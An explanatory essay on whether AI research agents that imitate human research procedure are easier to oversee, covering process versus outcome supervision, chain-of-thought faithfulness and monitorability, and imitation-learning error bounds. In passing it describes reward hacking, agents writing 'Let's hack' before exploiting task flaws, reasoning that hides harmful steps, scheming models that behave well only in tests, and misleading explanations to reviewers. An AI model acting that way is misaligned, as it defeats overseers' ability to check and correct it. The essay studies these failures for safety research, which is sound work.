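# Imitating human research procedure as a source of legibility and safety in AI agents

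## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as a code runner or a search engine. Companies and universities now give agents research tasks such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and reporting results. An agent's scaffold is the program and instructions around the model that set the steps it takes and the tools it has. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observations and results. The overseer is the person, or the program standing in for that person, who decides whether to believe the result.

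Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think an AI agent is easier to oversee when it does research the way people do. Such an agent states a hypothesis, tries a small test before a large one, checks its results and writes down its reasons. The alternative is an agent trained only to get good results, by whatever method. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contains an earlier, related idea, in which the research organisation favoured systems that imitate actions a human supervisor would approve in foresight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, argues that users need to review an agent's working as well as its output, because the agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons.

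The claim bundles together four links:

1. People's research has a recognisable procedure.
2. An agent can acquire that procedure by imitation.
3. An overseer checks a familiar procedure more easily than an unfamiliar one.
4. Strong optimization for results wears the procedure away.

Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false, so each needs separate evidence. To test whether research has a recognisable procedure, an experimenter could give experienced reviewers the same record and see whether they agree on which steps are present and which are missing. Testing whether agents imitate that procedure requires comparing their trajectories with people's on the same tasks. To test whether imitation helps an overseer, an experimenter could plant errors in records that follow human procedure and in records that do not, then compare how many errors reviewers find and how long they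 take. If training for results erodes the imitation, the change should be visible in one agent's trajectories from before, during and after that training.

The point about wear explains why an agent trained only for results might lack human procedure, which makes imitation look worthwhile. It also means that an agent first taught human procedure and then trained hard for results may keep little of what it learned by imitation.

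Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect research agents to make "alien mistakes", errors unlike the ones people make, which reviewers may miss even when the fix is simple. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and name the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test read what the test is for. A reviewer is unlikely to look for this mistake because a human researcher is unlikely to make it. This gives overseers a reason to favour human procedure. But Bowkis and colleagues also point out that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers do not catch, and work that looks familiar is the kind that wins approval.

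None of the four links is about safety. To conclude that an agent that is easy to check is also safe, we must further assume that the overseer finds the faults that matter in time and acts on them.

### How training shapes an agent

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model learns to predict an enormous collection of data, much of it text that people wrote. Pretraining is already a form of imitation learning, which means training a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. If the examples are worked solutions to the kind of task the model will face, this is fine-tuning on demonstrations. Demonstrations can also come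 from another model. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so any human procedure the student picks up comes through the teacher.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nothing in this process requires the behaviour to resemble a person's. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the tests pass or the answer matches the expected one. Process supervision also judges or rewards the steps of the work, for instance by giving credit for running a baseline before changing anything.

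Training on step rewards can favour different actions from training on final results, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a precise condition for when this happens. Let Q(h, a) be the expected total step reward, with later steps discounted, from taking action a after history h and then acting to maximise that total until the run ends. Training on step rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best final results only if, after every history, some action that is best for the final result has a higher Q than every action that is not. If the highest Q is shared by actions of both kinds, the two kinds of training may favour different actions, and if only actions that are not best for the final result have the highest Q, they must. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for each test it documents. If documenting ten trivial tests brings more total reward than running the one experiment that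 would fix the problem, the agent learns to document trivial tests, even if each reward looked sensible on its own.

That agent would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing to do what the measure stands for. Drift, a related problem, is movement away from the initial procedure or goal, and it can happen during training or within one long run. Developers often limit drift in training with a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps preserve human procedure only to the extent that the reference model already followed it.

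The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. It is the part of a trajectory that most resembles a researcher's notes, and the part whose form outcome rewards constrain least. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that training that relies heavily on outcome rewards may give a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, whereas older training shaped models almost entirely through data that people had produced or judged. Earlier experiments with outcome rewards had already produced drift away from legible English. The paper does not treat process supervision as a simple cure, because direct pressure on the reasoning text could make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions. How much a record must contain also depends on a model's no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a problem it can solve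 without writing out any reasoning.

### What researchers do

An empirical machine learning project has roughly four stages. The first is choosing a problem. The researcher reads existing work to find an open question, takes a question from a mentor, or replicates a published result in order to extend it.

Exploration comes next, and outsiders tend to underrate it. The researcher often has a vague question and a suspicion that something interesting is there, but no hypothesis. To gain information, they run many quick, crude experiments, plot a lot, note odd results, and regularly check whether they have learned anything in the last few hours. Beginners get stuck here because they think they should already have a clear hypothesis.

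Testing begins once the researcher can write down a claim and say what evidence would count against it. A good experiment would give different results under rival explanations. The researcher compares the new method with a strong simple one, looks for bugs, and tries to disprove the result. Many hypotheses fail at this stage, and others turn out to be badly posed, which sends the project back to exploration. The researcher then writes up a few of the claims that held up, with the evidence that would persuade a sceptic and the limits of that evidence, and often discovers while writing that an experiment is missing.

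The order of the steps is loose, so an overseer cannot check them against a fixed sequence. An overseer can recognize the procedure more dependably by whether the researcher can state the purpose of each step, and whether many steps produce something another person can examine separately, such as a plan, a baseline or a failed test.

People follow this procedure imperfectly, and even following it well does not guarantee truth. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. It was widely accepted without supporting evidence until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to give it up. Repeated work by many people corrected the error, but this kind of correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. An agent that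 copies how individual researchers work therefore also copies their errors, and may not have a research community to correct them.

### Two runs at the same task

Suppose a user asks an agent to raise the accuracy of a classifier that sorts photographs of leaves by plant disease. The agent has labelled photographs for training and a separate validation set for measuring accuracy.

In the careful run, the agent first looks at the photographs the classifier gets wrong. Most of them involve two diseases that cause similar spots. The agent writes down two possible explanations: the people who labelled the photographs confused the two diseases, or the software shrinks each image so far that the difference disappears. It can test both without full training. It inspects a small sample of labels, which look sound, and trains a small classifier on larger images, which helps. The agent starts full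 training only after these tests. It trains the new version several times from different random starting points, and trains the old version equally often for comparison. Finally, it measures both on photographs it has not used to make any of its choices. The agent reports the improvement, the spread between repeated trainings, and the failed explanation about labels.

In the search run, the agent writes a loop that changes the learning rate, the size of the network, the way it crops images or the random starting point, trains the result, and scores it on the validation set. After several hundred variants, the agent hands over the one with the highest score. The winner may well use larger images too, but the trajectory contains no reason for that choice, because the choice did not depend on one. The winning score also overstates how good the classifier is, because it is partly luck to score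 highest among several hundred noisy measurements on the same photographs. An overseer can expose an inflated score by testing the winner on new photographs, but that test will not explain the improvement or show whether it would survive a change of camera.

The two runs differ in whether a result changes the agent's view of the problem and so determines what it tries next. The number of experiments is a poor way to tell them apart, since a person in the exploration stage may also run dozens. An outcome reward doesn't measure how the agent chose its experiments. If both classifiers reach the same accuracy, the two runs receive the same reward, and if the search produces a slightly more accurate classifier, it receives more.

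A well-known real counterpart to the search run is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It gives an agent a training script and a fixed amount of computing time, typically five minutes per experiment. According to VentureBeat, the agent forms a hypothesis for an improvement, edits the code, runs the experiment, and keeps the change if the validation score improves. Otherwise, it reverts the change and tries again. One overnight run completed 126 experiments. Willison (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant outside machine learning, to the company's template software, Liquid. He found dozens of small optimizations that together made Liquid 53% faster at parsing and rendering.

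So the search run is realistic, and it can be very useful when the score measures what the user wants, as running time largely does. Autoresearch is somewhere between the two runs, because each experiment starts with a hypothesis, as a researcher's would, but the score alone determines whether a change is kept.

### Five properties that come apart

The claim tempts people to slide from "this looks like research" to "this is safe". Five properties lie along that slide.

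| Property | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Does the procedure look like a person's? |
| Legibility | How easily can an overseer follow and check what the agent did and why? |
| Faithfulness | How far does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer or action? |
| Monitorability | How well can an observer predict properties of the model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions and outputs? |
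| Safety | Does the agent avoid serious harm, including when nobody is checking? |

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on the legibility of their models' reasoning, but they define legibility differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

A record of work can be human-like without being faithful to what happened. In a laboratory, a student might try twenty analyses in a week, find one that works, and then write up a notebook in which the hypothesis comes first and the experiment confirms it. The notebook shows good procedure, but the work didn't happen in that order. Language models can do something similar on a small scale. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal computation the company's model Claude used to add 36 and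 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If that is right, imitation made Claude's account both human-like and wrong.

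A model can also write in a human manner without reasoning soundly. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) includes an experiment in which a second language model judged the quality of a small model's reasoning, and those judgements formed part of the small model's reward. The small model often came to write informally, like someone thinking aloud. The judge may have been rewarding self-questioning prose as a stand-in for care, whether or not the intermediate claims were true. This was an impression from reading the outputs, not a measured effect, but it shows how easily a model could come to look like a careful researcher.

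Reasoning can be legible without being good. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, even when it is confused or tells the reader nothing about the final answer. They distinguish legibility from coverage, which measures whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. For example, reasoning with perfect coverage is illegible to a user who cannot read the language it is written in.

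Researchers confuse faithfulness with monitorability more often than any other pair of these terms. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one case with evidence of faithfulness but not monitorability, and one of the reverse. In the first, models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal activity that tracked whether its reasoning identified a flaw. Suppressing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the answer. Yet a jury of three other language models could not use any such connection to grade the analyses reliably. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but its grades were only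 42% accurate, when always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. It unanimously accepted one account of a memory overflow that human reviewers rejected as technically impossible.

In the second case, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones in a small set of cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, and seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. The faithfulness of the reasoning remained unknown even though the monitor succeeded.

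Monitorability does not depend on human-likeness either. DiffusionGemma is a language model that fills in whole blocks of text at once, which is not how a person writes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares it with Gemma, a conventional model, and finds that monitors do about equally well on both. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma still works through its blocks in sequence.

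Safety is the property least connected to the others. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a task. Such reasoning is easy to monitor, but the behaviour is still bad, and the openness helps only if someone reads the line and stops the run. They also warn that reasoning can look harmless because the model did the harmful part without writing it down. An agent can also be safe with none of the other properties. If the search run happens on a sealed machine that holds only leaf photographs and a training program, the worst it can do is waste electricity and report an inflated score. Its safety then comes from the limits on what it can reach, and would be the same if its trajectory were unreadable.

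## Why human-like research might be easier to oversee

People who want AI agents to do research in a human way rely on three arguments, which they often don't distinguish. The foresight argument is that overseers should judge each step before the agent takes it, because the agent then gains nothing by gaming a later measurement. The familiarity argument is that reviewers know how human research goes wrong, so they know where to look. The bounds argument is that a system that reasons as people do will have roughly human limits. Each argument depends on a different assumption about the agent, so an agent could satisfy one and fail the other two.

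### Judging a step before anyone takes it

The foresight argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on a measured result strengthens whatever raises the measurement, including tampering with it.
2. If overseers score each step on how sound it looks in advance, no later measurement can affect the score.
3. Therefore, training on those scores never rewards an agent for gaming a later measurement.

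Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the forum version of *The spectrum* by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, makes this case. It places machine learning systems on a range from process-based systems, which work through steps that people can understand and supervise, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimize as a whole for their final results. People already trust much work because of its process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

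The essay's main example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. Ought suggests this procedure:

1. Clarify the question. Which kind of iron and which supplement? What benefit does the person hope for, and how will they decide whether to take it?
2. Search for papers, using the question and related terms.
3. For each study, check that it addresses this question or a close one, in people similar to the reader. Check that it is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance, or a combined analysis of such trials. Check that its risk of bias is acceptable and that nobody has found a glaring flaw in it.
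4. Discard every study that fails any of these checks.
5. If any studies remain, combine them into a short answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

To automate a human research procedure, a developer trains a model on each step separately, using people's demonstrations or judgements of that step. A model can learn to divide a task into steps in the same way. A reviewer can then check a single step, such as whether the model correctly classified a study as a randomized trial, without knowing what the final answer should be. Training on outcomes would instead adjust all the steps together to raise a final score, such as readers' ratings of the answer. If readers prefer cheerful answers, this training would bias the search towards cheerful studies, and a reviewer would find no step at which anyone had chosen to do that.

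Most real systems fall between the extremes. Ought gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. It divided the task roughly as a person would, but it learned which searches to make from people's ratings of its final answers. A system can also have separate parts with sensible names without being process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, has a component that looks like a model of how the game works. Because training adjusted all the components together to win games, that component need not represent the game in a form anyone can interpret.

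Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. The first is practical. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a vaccine policy over several decades, arrive too late to train on, but people can judge the reasoning now. The second is safety. Outcome measures record whether things seem good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the sensors or institutions behind the measurement than to do the job. They call process supervision "safety by construction", but their argument does not support a claim that strong. It covers only what training rewards, and an agent can pick up harmful behaviour that nobody rewarded.

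The foresight argument favours steps that people can evaluate, whether or not a human would take them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), who built a training method on the same principle, point out that an agent could invent a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. Imitating human researchers is a convenient way to get steps that people can evaluate, because people can usually judge the steps that humans usually take.

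### What happens between the visible steps

The best-developed criticism is in AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), which responds to a version of the idea in Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). Byrnes imagines asking an AI to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks, prints a proposed next step, carries it out, then repeats the process. People check a random sample of the printouts and use their verdicts to train the AI.

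Each printout is the outcome of a stretch of thinking that nobody saw, even though the printouts look like a process when read in order. Under Karnofsky's definition, the AI could think for five hours in a way no person could follow, as long as it had no contact with the outside world during that time. Byrnes therefore found the name "process-based" close to a "shell game". The overseer hopes the readable steps reflect what the AI is doing, but the method doesn't guarantee that they show all of it.

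After a long exchange with Karnofsky, the critic concluded that the method solves a real problem. The AI is cut off from the world while it thinks, reviewers judge its proposal before anyone acts on it, and each training update changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. He credited these features rather than the readability of the steps. Suppose an AI working for a company slightly misleads a supplier and gets a better price. Training on results would strengthen the habit, and then bolder versions of it. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the better price would not affect training. The critic accepts the foresight argument on this point.

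Byrnes sees two remaining dangers. The first is that training still rewards proposals that look better to reviewers than they are, and the explanations attached to them could become manipulative, or simply false where reviewers cannot check. He agrees with Karnofsky that this is a milder problem than an AI that learns to manipulate the outside world. He worries more about the second danger, that the AI will acquire aims nobody intended. Predicting the consequences a reviewer cares about helps an AI predict the reviewer's verdict, and an AI that does this well could itself come to want certain consequences. Training would not remove such a want as long as acting on it also pleased the reviewer. The trouble would come in some unfamiliar situation where it did not. Karnofsky considers this less likely than trouble from rewarding bad outcomes directly. Byrnes still considers it a massive unsolved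 problem that process supervision does little to solve.

His stronger objection is that an AI trained this way might accomplish very little. Suppose it is designing an aircraft and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper the steel. This might be the right question, but a reviewer who has not followed the project cannot distinguish it from a thousand similar questions that would not help. To tell them apart, the reviewer might have to redo much of the project.

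The problem is worse for steps meant to learn something. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The reviewer can ask whether a person would be unsure, but can't check whether the AI is. Training will therefore favour purchases that sound informative to a reviewer over ones that would resolve the AI's own confusion. This matters a great deal for research, where exploration consists largely of steps a researcher takes to settle private doubts. If reviewers approve only experiments that look worthwhile to an outsider, they may remove much of what makes exploration productive.

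A final drawback is that the AI has to forgo good options it cannot justify to people. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played move 37 against Lee Sedol, the reasons for the move were obscure to human experts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work influenced both Ought and Karnofsky, described the same difficulty with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, which means judging the AI by results again, or refuse and permanently give up whatever the AI could have achieved through reasoning that people do not understand.

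Reviewers can spend longer on each check and use other AI systems to help, which Byrnes accepts would reduce this disadvantage without removing it. He expects future AI to learn in a way closer to a human brain than to a language model, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. For the systems of 2023, he thought there might be no disadvantage, or even an advantage. Today's research agents are language models, and a reviewer who can read their chain of thought has more context than the reviewer in the aircraft example, to the extent that the chain of thought is faithful.

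Ought's version also differs from Karnofsky's because it tries to limit how much unseen computation goes into each step. Byrnes leaves that version aside, but says that if each step involved only a little hidden thinking, he would stop worrying that the AI might suddenly turn on its overseers. He would also doubt that it could do anything very useful. The argument therefore depends on the size of the steps, because a longer unseen stretch lets an agent solve harder problems but also leaves more for the reviewer to miss.

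### The pull of outcome training

Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect process-based systems to win on performance alone. They conceded that training all of a system's parts together can almost always improve it on any single metric, and that the parts then soon lose their separate meanings. In both image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured systems.

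They hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect its own structure. One component would propose changes, and another would reject any change that blurred the components' roles, even if it improved results. A commenter on the essay asked why the people running such a system would keep that rule when dropping it would give them a better product. The commenter thought economics offered more hope, since many products can share the cost of a general-purpose vision component, for example, while the developer of a system trained as a whole for one job has to pay for all of its training. Another commenter doubted that elaborate processes stay easy to check as they grow, since a reader may struggle to predict how a program of several thousand lines will fail, even though people wrote every line.

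Ought's more modest fallback argument was that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will want an alternative for their most important uses, and it must be good enough by then for them to switch. Since 2022, the field has instead moved towards relying heavily on outcome rewards, as Korbak and colleagues describe. Measuring how much performance an agent loses by following a fixed procedure is more useful here than predicting which approach will win.

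Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun off Elicit, the AI research assistant that came out of its own programme, as a separate company. Ought sold the new company the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff there. It expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits. Elicit reported at the time that more than 200,000 researchers used its tool each month to find papers and extract information from them, which are both steps in the iron-supplement procedure. The tool's popularity shows that people find help with those steps useful, but it doesn't test whether supervising the steps prevents gaming.

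### Knowing where to look

The familiarity argument starts from the reviewer's experience:

1. Reviewers know the common ways in which human research goes wrong.
2. An agent that follows human procedure mostly goes wrong in the same ways.
3. Therefore, reviewers know where to look for the agent's mistakes.

Reviewers are better at judging human research in some fields than in others. An experienced reviewer of a machine learning paper asks whether test data leaked into the training set, whether the researchers tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, and how many analyses they tried before the one they report. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, argues that people have a strong record of judging research when experiments or formal proofs can settle disputes, but a much weaker one in philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and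 argue, and disagreements persist. Some alignment research resembles philosophy in this way, such as theories that no one can yet test about how an AI might come to deceive its developers. Reviewers' familiarity with human research should therefore help them more with agents that run experiments than with agents that write theory.

The premise about agents is weaker because it depends on agents copying people's mistakes along with their steps. An agent can follow a familiar step and still make an inhuman mistake. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, the agent with the revealing file name was following good procedure when it wrote a test.

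An agent that copies people's faults may also copy their dishonesty and self-deception. Researchers sometimes invent data, and far more often they persuade themselves that they had expected a result all along. Defenders of the argument can reply that science has countermeasures for familiar faults. Journals ask for raw data, and researchers can register a hypothesis before they collect any. An overseer can demand the same of an agent and enforce it more strictly, because software can store every version of a plan with the time the agent wrote it. This reply works for faults that leave traces, but less well for rationalised records like the student's notebook, because a reviewer who sees the expected steps in the expected order may check less carefully.

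Carlsmith raises a further difficulty, based on the distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the physics or find out who wrote it and how. Most real judgements combine the two. A scientist reading a colleague's paper can check its content, but also has good reason to think that the colleague was mostly trying to do honest work. That kind of evidence is harder to get with an AI, so the checks on its output have to be better.

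"Process" is broader here than in Ought's essay. It includes the agent itself and how developers made it, as well as the steps it took on one project. This broader definition exposes a gap in the familiarity argument. Reviewers of human research have never had to rely on the record alone, because they also know about the sort of person who produces such a record. An agent that imitates the record does not give reviewers the same knowledge about itself.

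Imitation might close the gap if it went deep enough. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on the work of a top researcher called Bob. If developers had good reason to trust the AI to act like Bob even on problems where nobody could check its output, they would quickly have an automated researcher as good as Bob. He is very uncertain whether this would work, partly because the training data would contain what Bob produced but not what he thought, and partly because there may be too little of it. Developers could test the AI on problems they can check, but a scheming AI could behave like Bob in the tests and differently afterwards.

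### Grading how an agent changes its mind

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) starts from the worry that people who cannot do a piece of research cannot train an AI to do it either, because they will reward their own mistakes. Clymer suggests that developers score agents on how they handle evidence, including whether they change their views by a sensible amount when they learn something and whether they notice which uncertainties matter. Reviewers may recognise good handling of evidence even when they do not know the right answer.

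Graders tend to reward agreement with themselves, so developers would choose training questions on which graders have no strong opinion. For example, they would do better to ask how student loan policy affects university enrolment than whether guns should be legal. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and combine their advice, to reduce the effect of any one grader's bias. To check the result, they could withhold everything published after 2020 from the agents and see whether they made good forecasts or rediscovered important results from later years.

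Clymer also describes a version that relies on imitation. Developers would select very able people from across the political spectrum, train agents to predict what those people do, and have the agents research a question at length and debate it. If the copies were faithful, trusting them would be at least as wise as trusting the people. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and copying a careful thinker faithfully is the hardest problem in this area.

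He acknowledges that an agent whose real aim was approval would also appear to weigh evidence well, because doing so earns approval. It would stop when doing so no longer earned approval. He therefore makes the proposal conditional on separate research that rules out serious misalignment. To meet this condition, agents need only be about as earnest as the people they would replace.

Some commenters on the proposal thought this standard hid the problem. One pointed out that the dangerous kind of bad research is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The reply was that agents trained to hunt for subtle flaws would find the kinds people can recognise, but this leaves out the kinds people don't recognise, which were the original worry. Another objection was that people have long experience of how human aims change, but no comparable experience with AI. A lawyer may discover that he no longer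 cares about the law and become a monk, but an AI's aims could shift in more numerous and much stranger ways.

Clymer's approach still improves on the simple familiarity argument in one respect. Reviewers using it look for what separated the two leaf-disease runs, so the search run would score badly no matter how human its individual experiments looked.

### Staying within human limits

The bounds argument makes the largest claim about safety:

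1. A system that reasons as people do, for the reasons people do, will have roughly human abilities and fail in roughly human ways.
2. Societies know how to live with agents of roughly human ability.
3. Therefore, familiar institutions can keep such a system within tolerable limits.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed building systems of this kind in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from Conjecture, a London AI safety company that Leahy ran. They wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A conventional chess engine plays well by examining an enormous number of positions, while a strong human player examines few and relies on recognising patterns and forming a plan. Both might choose the same move, but an observer would need to know the reasons to predict how each will play in an unusual position, or how much better it might get.

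Leahy and Alfour would accept a neural network, an ordinary program or a mixture of the two, as long as it did what the corresponding piece of human reasoning would do and nothing else went on underneath. The proposal therefore does not involve copying the brain. They use "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was. They compare this to the programming language Rust, in which a programmer must explicitly mark any code that lacks the usual safety guarantees. Their test of success is whether these systems could replace the people in any arrangement without much change in how the arrangement behaves.

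Cognitive Emulation is far stricter than training an agent to imitate how people do research. A language model that has learned to write like a careful scientist is a clear case of what the proposal calls Magic, since its developers do not know how it produces the text. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, it described a human method but used a different one. Cognitive Emulation addresses the objection that human-looking steps may rest on non-human computation by forbidding such computation, or at least requiring developers to label it. Ordinary imitation has no such rule, so supporters who want to use the bounds argument need another reason to think that an agent that writes like a person is limited like one.

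Byrnes, otherwise a critic, would mostly accept that an AI trained almost entirely to predict human-written text, with very little reinforcement learning, would make plans only when both the goal and the method were typical of people, and overthrowing humanity is not a typical human project. But he doubts that such training could produce an AI powerful enough to transform the world. He adds that long periods of hidden thinking between approved steps would weaken the protection, because the AI would be rewarded for inventing its own methods. On this view, the more reinforcement learning an agent has had, the less likely it is to keep to typical human goals and methods, and developers now use a great deal of it.

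Even a perfect emulation might not stay within human limits. A person who thinks a hundred times faster than other people, never sleeps and can make ten thousand copies of themselves does not have ordinary human abilities, even if each thought is ordinary. Human limits also change when people get better tools. After positional numerals came into use, schoolchildren could do arithmetic that had once required a specialist. Leahy and Alfour say that developers should understand these systems well enough to keep them at human level, so a defender of the argument could add limits on speed and copying. Those limits would then provide part of the safety that the argument attributes to human-like reasoning.

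The premise about society is also doubtful, since people lie and commit fraud, and some start wars. Leahy and Alfour argue that people know roughly when human thinking works acceptably and how bad its failures tend to be. They do not claim that it is inherently safe or would hold up under extreme conditions. This partly answers the objection, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of their proposal. They note that laws depend on human constraints beyond ability, including emotion, culture and the wish to stay alive, yet they expect that developers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires, making the systems easier to direct towards new tasks. A worker who does not fear prison or need anyone's good opinion is easier to direct but harder for a court or an employer to restrain, so the experience of governing people applies less as developers remove more of these traits.

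Leahy and Alfour concede as much about competition as Ought did. They call their approach a slower path to general AI and compare it to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that needed much specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was simpler in some ways and far stronger. Leahy and Alfour argue that the loss is worth accepting because human-level systems under firm control could speed up research on making more powerful ones safe. That plan requires the developers of stronger systems to wait, and they do not explain why those developers would.

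It also left out most of the engineering, which Conjecture withheld because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. That may have been prudent, but it left outsiders unable to judge the central claim that developers can build useful reasoning from parts they understand and show that nothing else is happening underneath. The company had 20 staff when Leahy reviewed its progress in *Conjecture: 2 Years* (2024). In March 2026, he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

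## How agents learn research procedure from people

Pretraining on human text and fine-tuning on demonstrations are both imitation, and they share one objective. A language model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the human text gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, training maximises

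L(θ) = log p_θ(x₁) + log p_θ(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, x₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". The sum equals the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. It is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the model gives every token a probability of 1. Tokens that the model gave a low probability reduce the sum most. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6.

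In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the text is a record of someone doing a task. The person's steps alternate with whatever the tools return, such as error messages and accuracy figures. Developers usually add up only the terms for what the person did:

L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action aₜ from the history hₜ. The action is what the demonstrator did at step t, and the history is everything before it, including the task, the earlier actions and their results. In the careful leaf-disease run, one history would end with the photographs that the classifier got wrong, and the next action would be to write down two explanations. Training makes the model more likely to write explanations like these after a similar history.

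The training objective doesn't measure whether an action was wise or how much a decision matters to the project. A sentence about setting photographs aside for a final test counts no more than an equally predictable sentence about folder names. The model also scores just as well when it predicts a step from the wrong cue. For example, people run a small experiment before a large one because it might make the large one unnecessary, but a model can predict the small experiment equally well by learning that one usually follows a paragraph headed "Plan".

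### How small errors grow

The model learns to predict the next step in histories that people produced, but during a run the agent has to continue its own history, including its mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this difference can make errors compound, so that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

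*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a bound on how much worse a learner performs than the expert it imitates. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the average probability that the learner departs from the expert's action in situations the expert reaches. Then the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10.

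To see where the square comes from, suppose all of the learner's errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake at that step. If the learner never recovers, it incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With the same error rate over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 1,000, the maximum possible cost for a run of that length.

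The bound is much lower if the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to and can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 1, the same run of 100 steps has an expected extra cost of at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. But when a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of the data, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no lower than before.

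An agent working on the leaf classifier might load the labels in the wrong order at the start, which would make the results of every later experiment meaningless. A person would probably become suspicious when accuracy was no better than chance, but if none of the demonstrators made this mistake, the demonstrations won't show how to respond. Developers also lose examples of recovery when they clean up the demonstrations by removing failed attempts.

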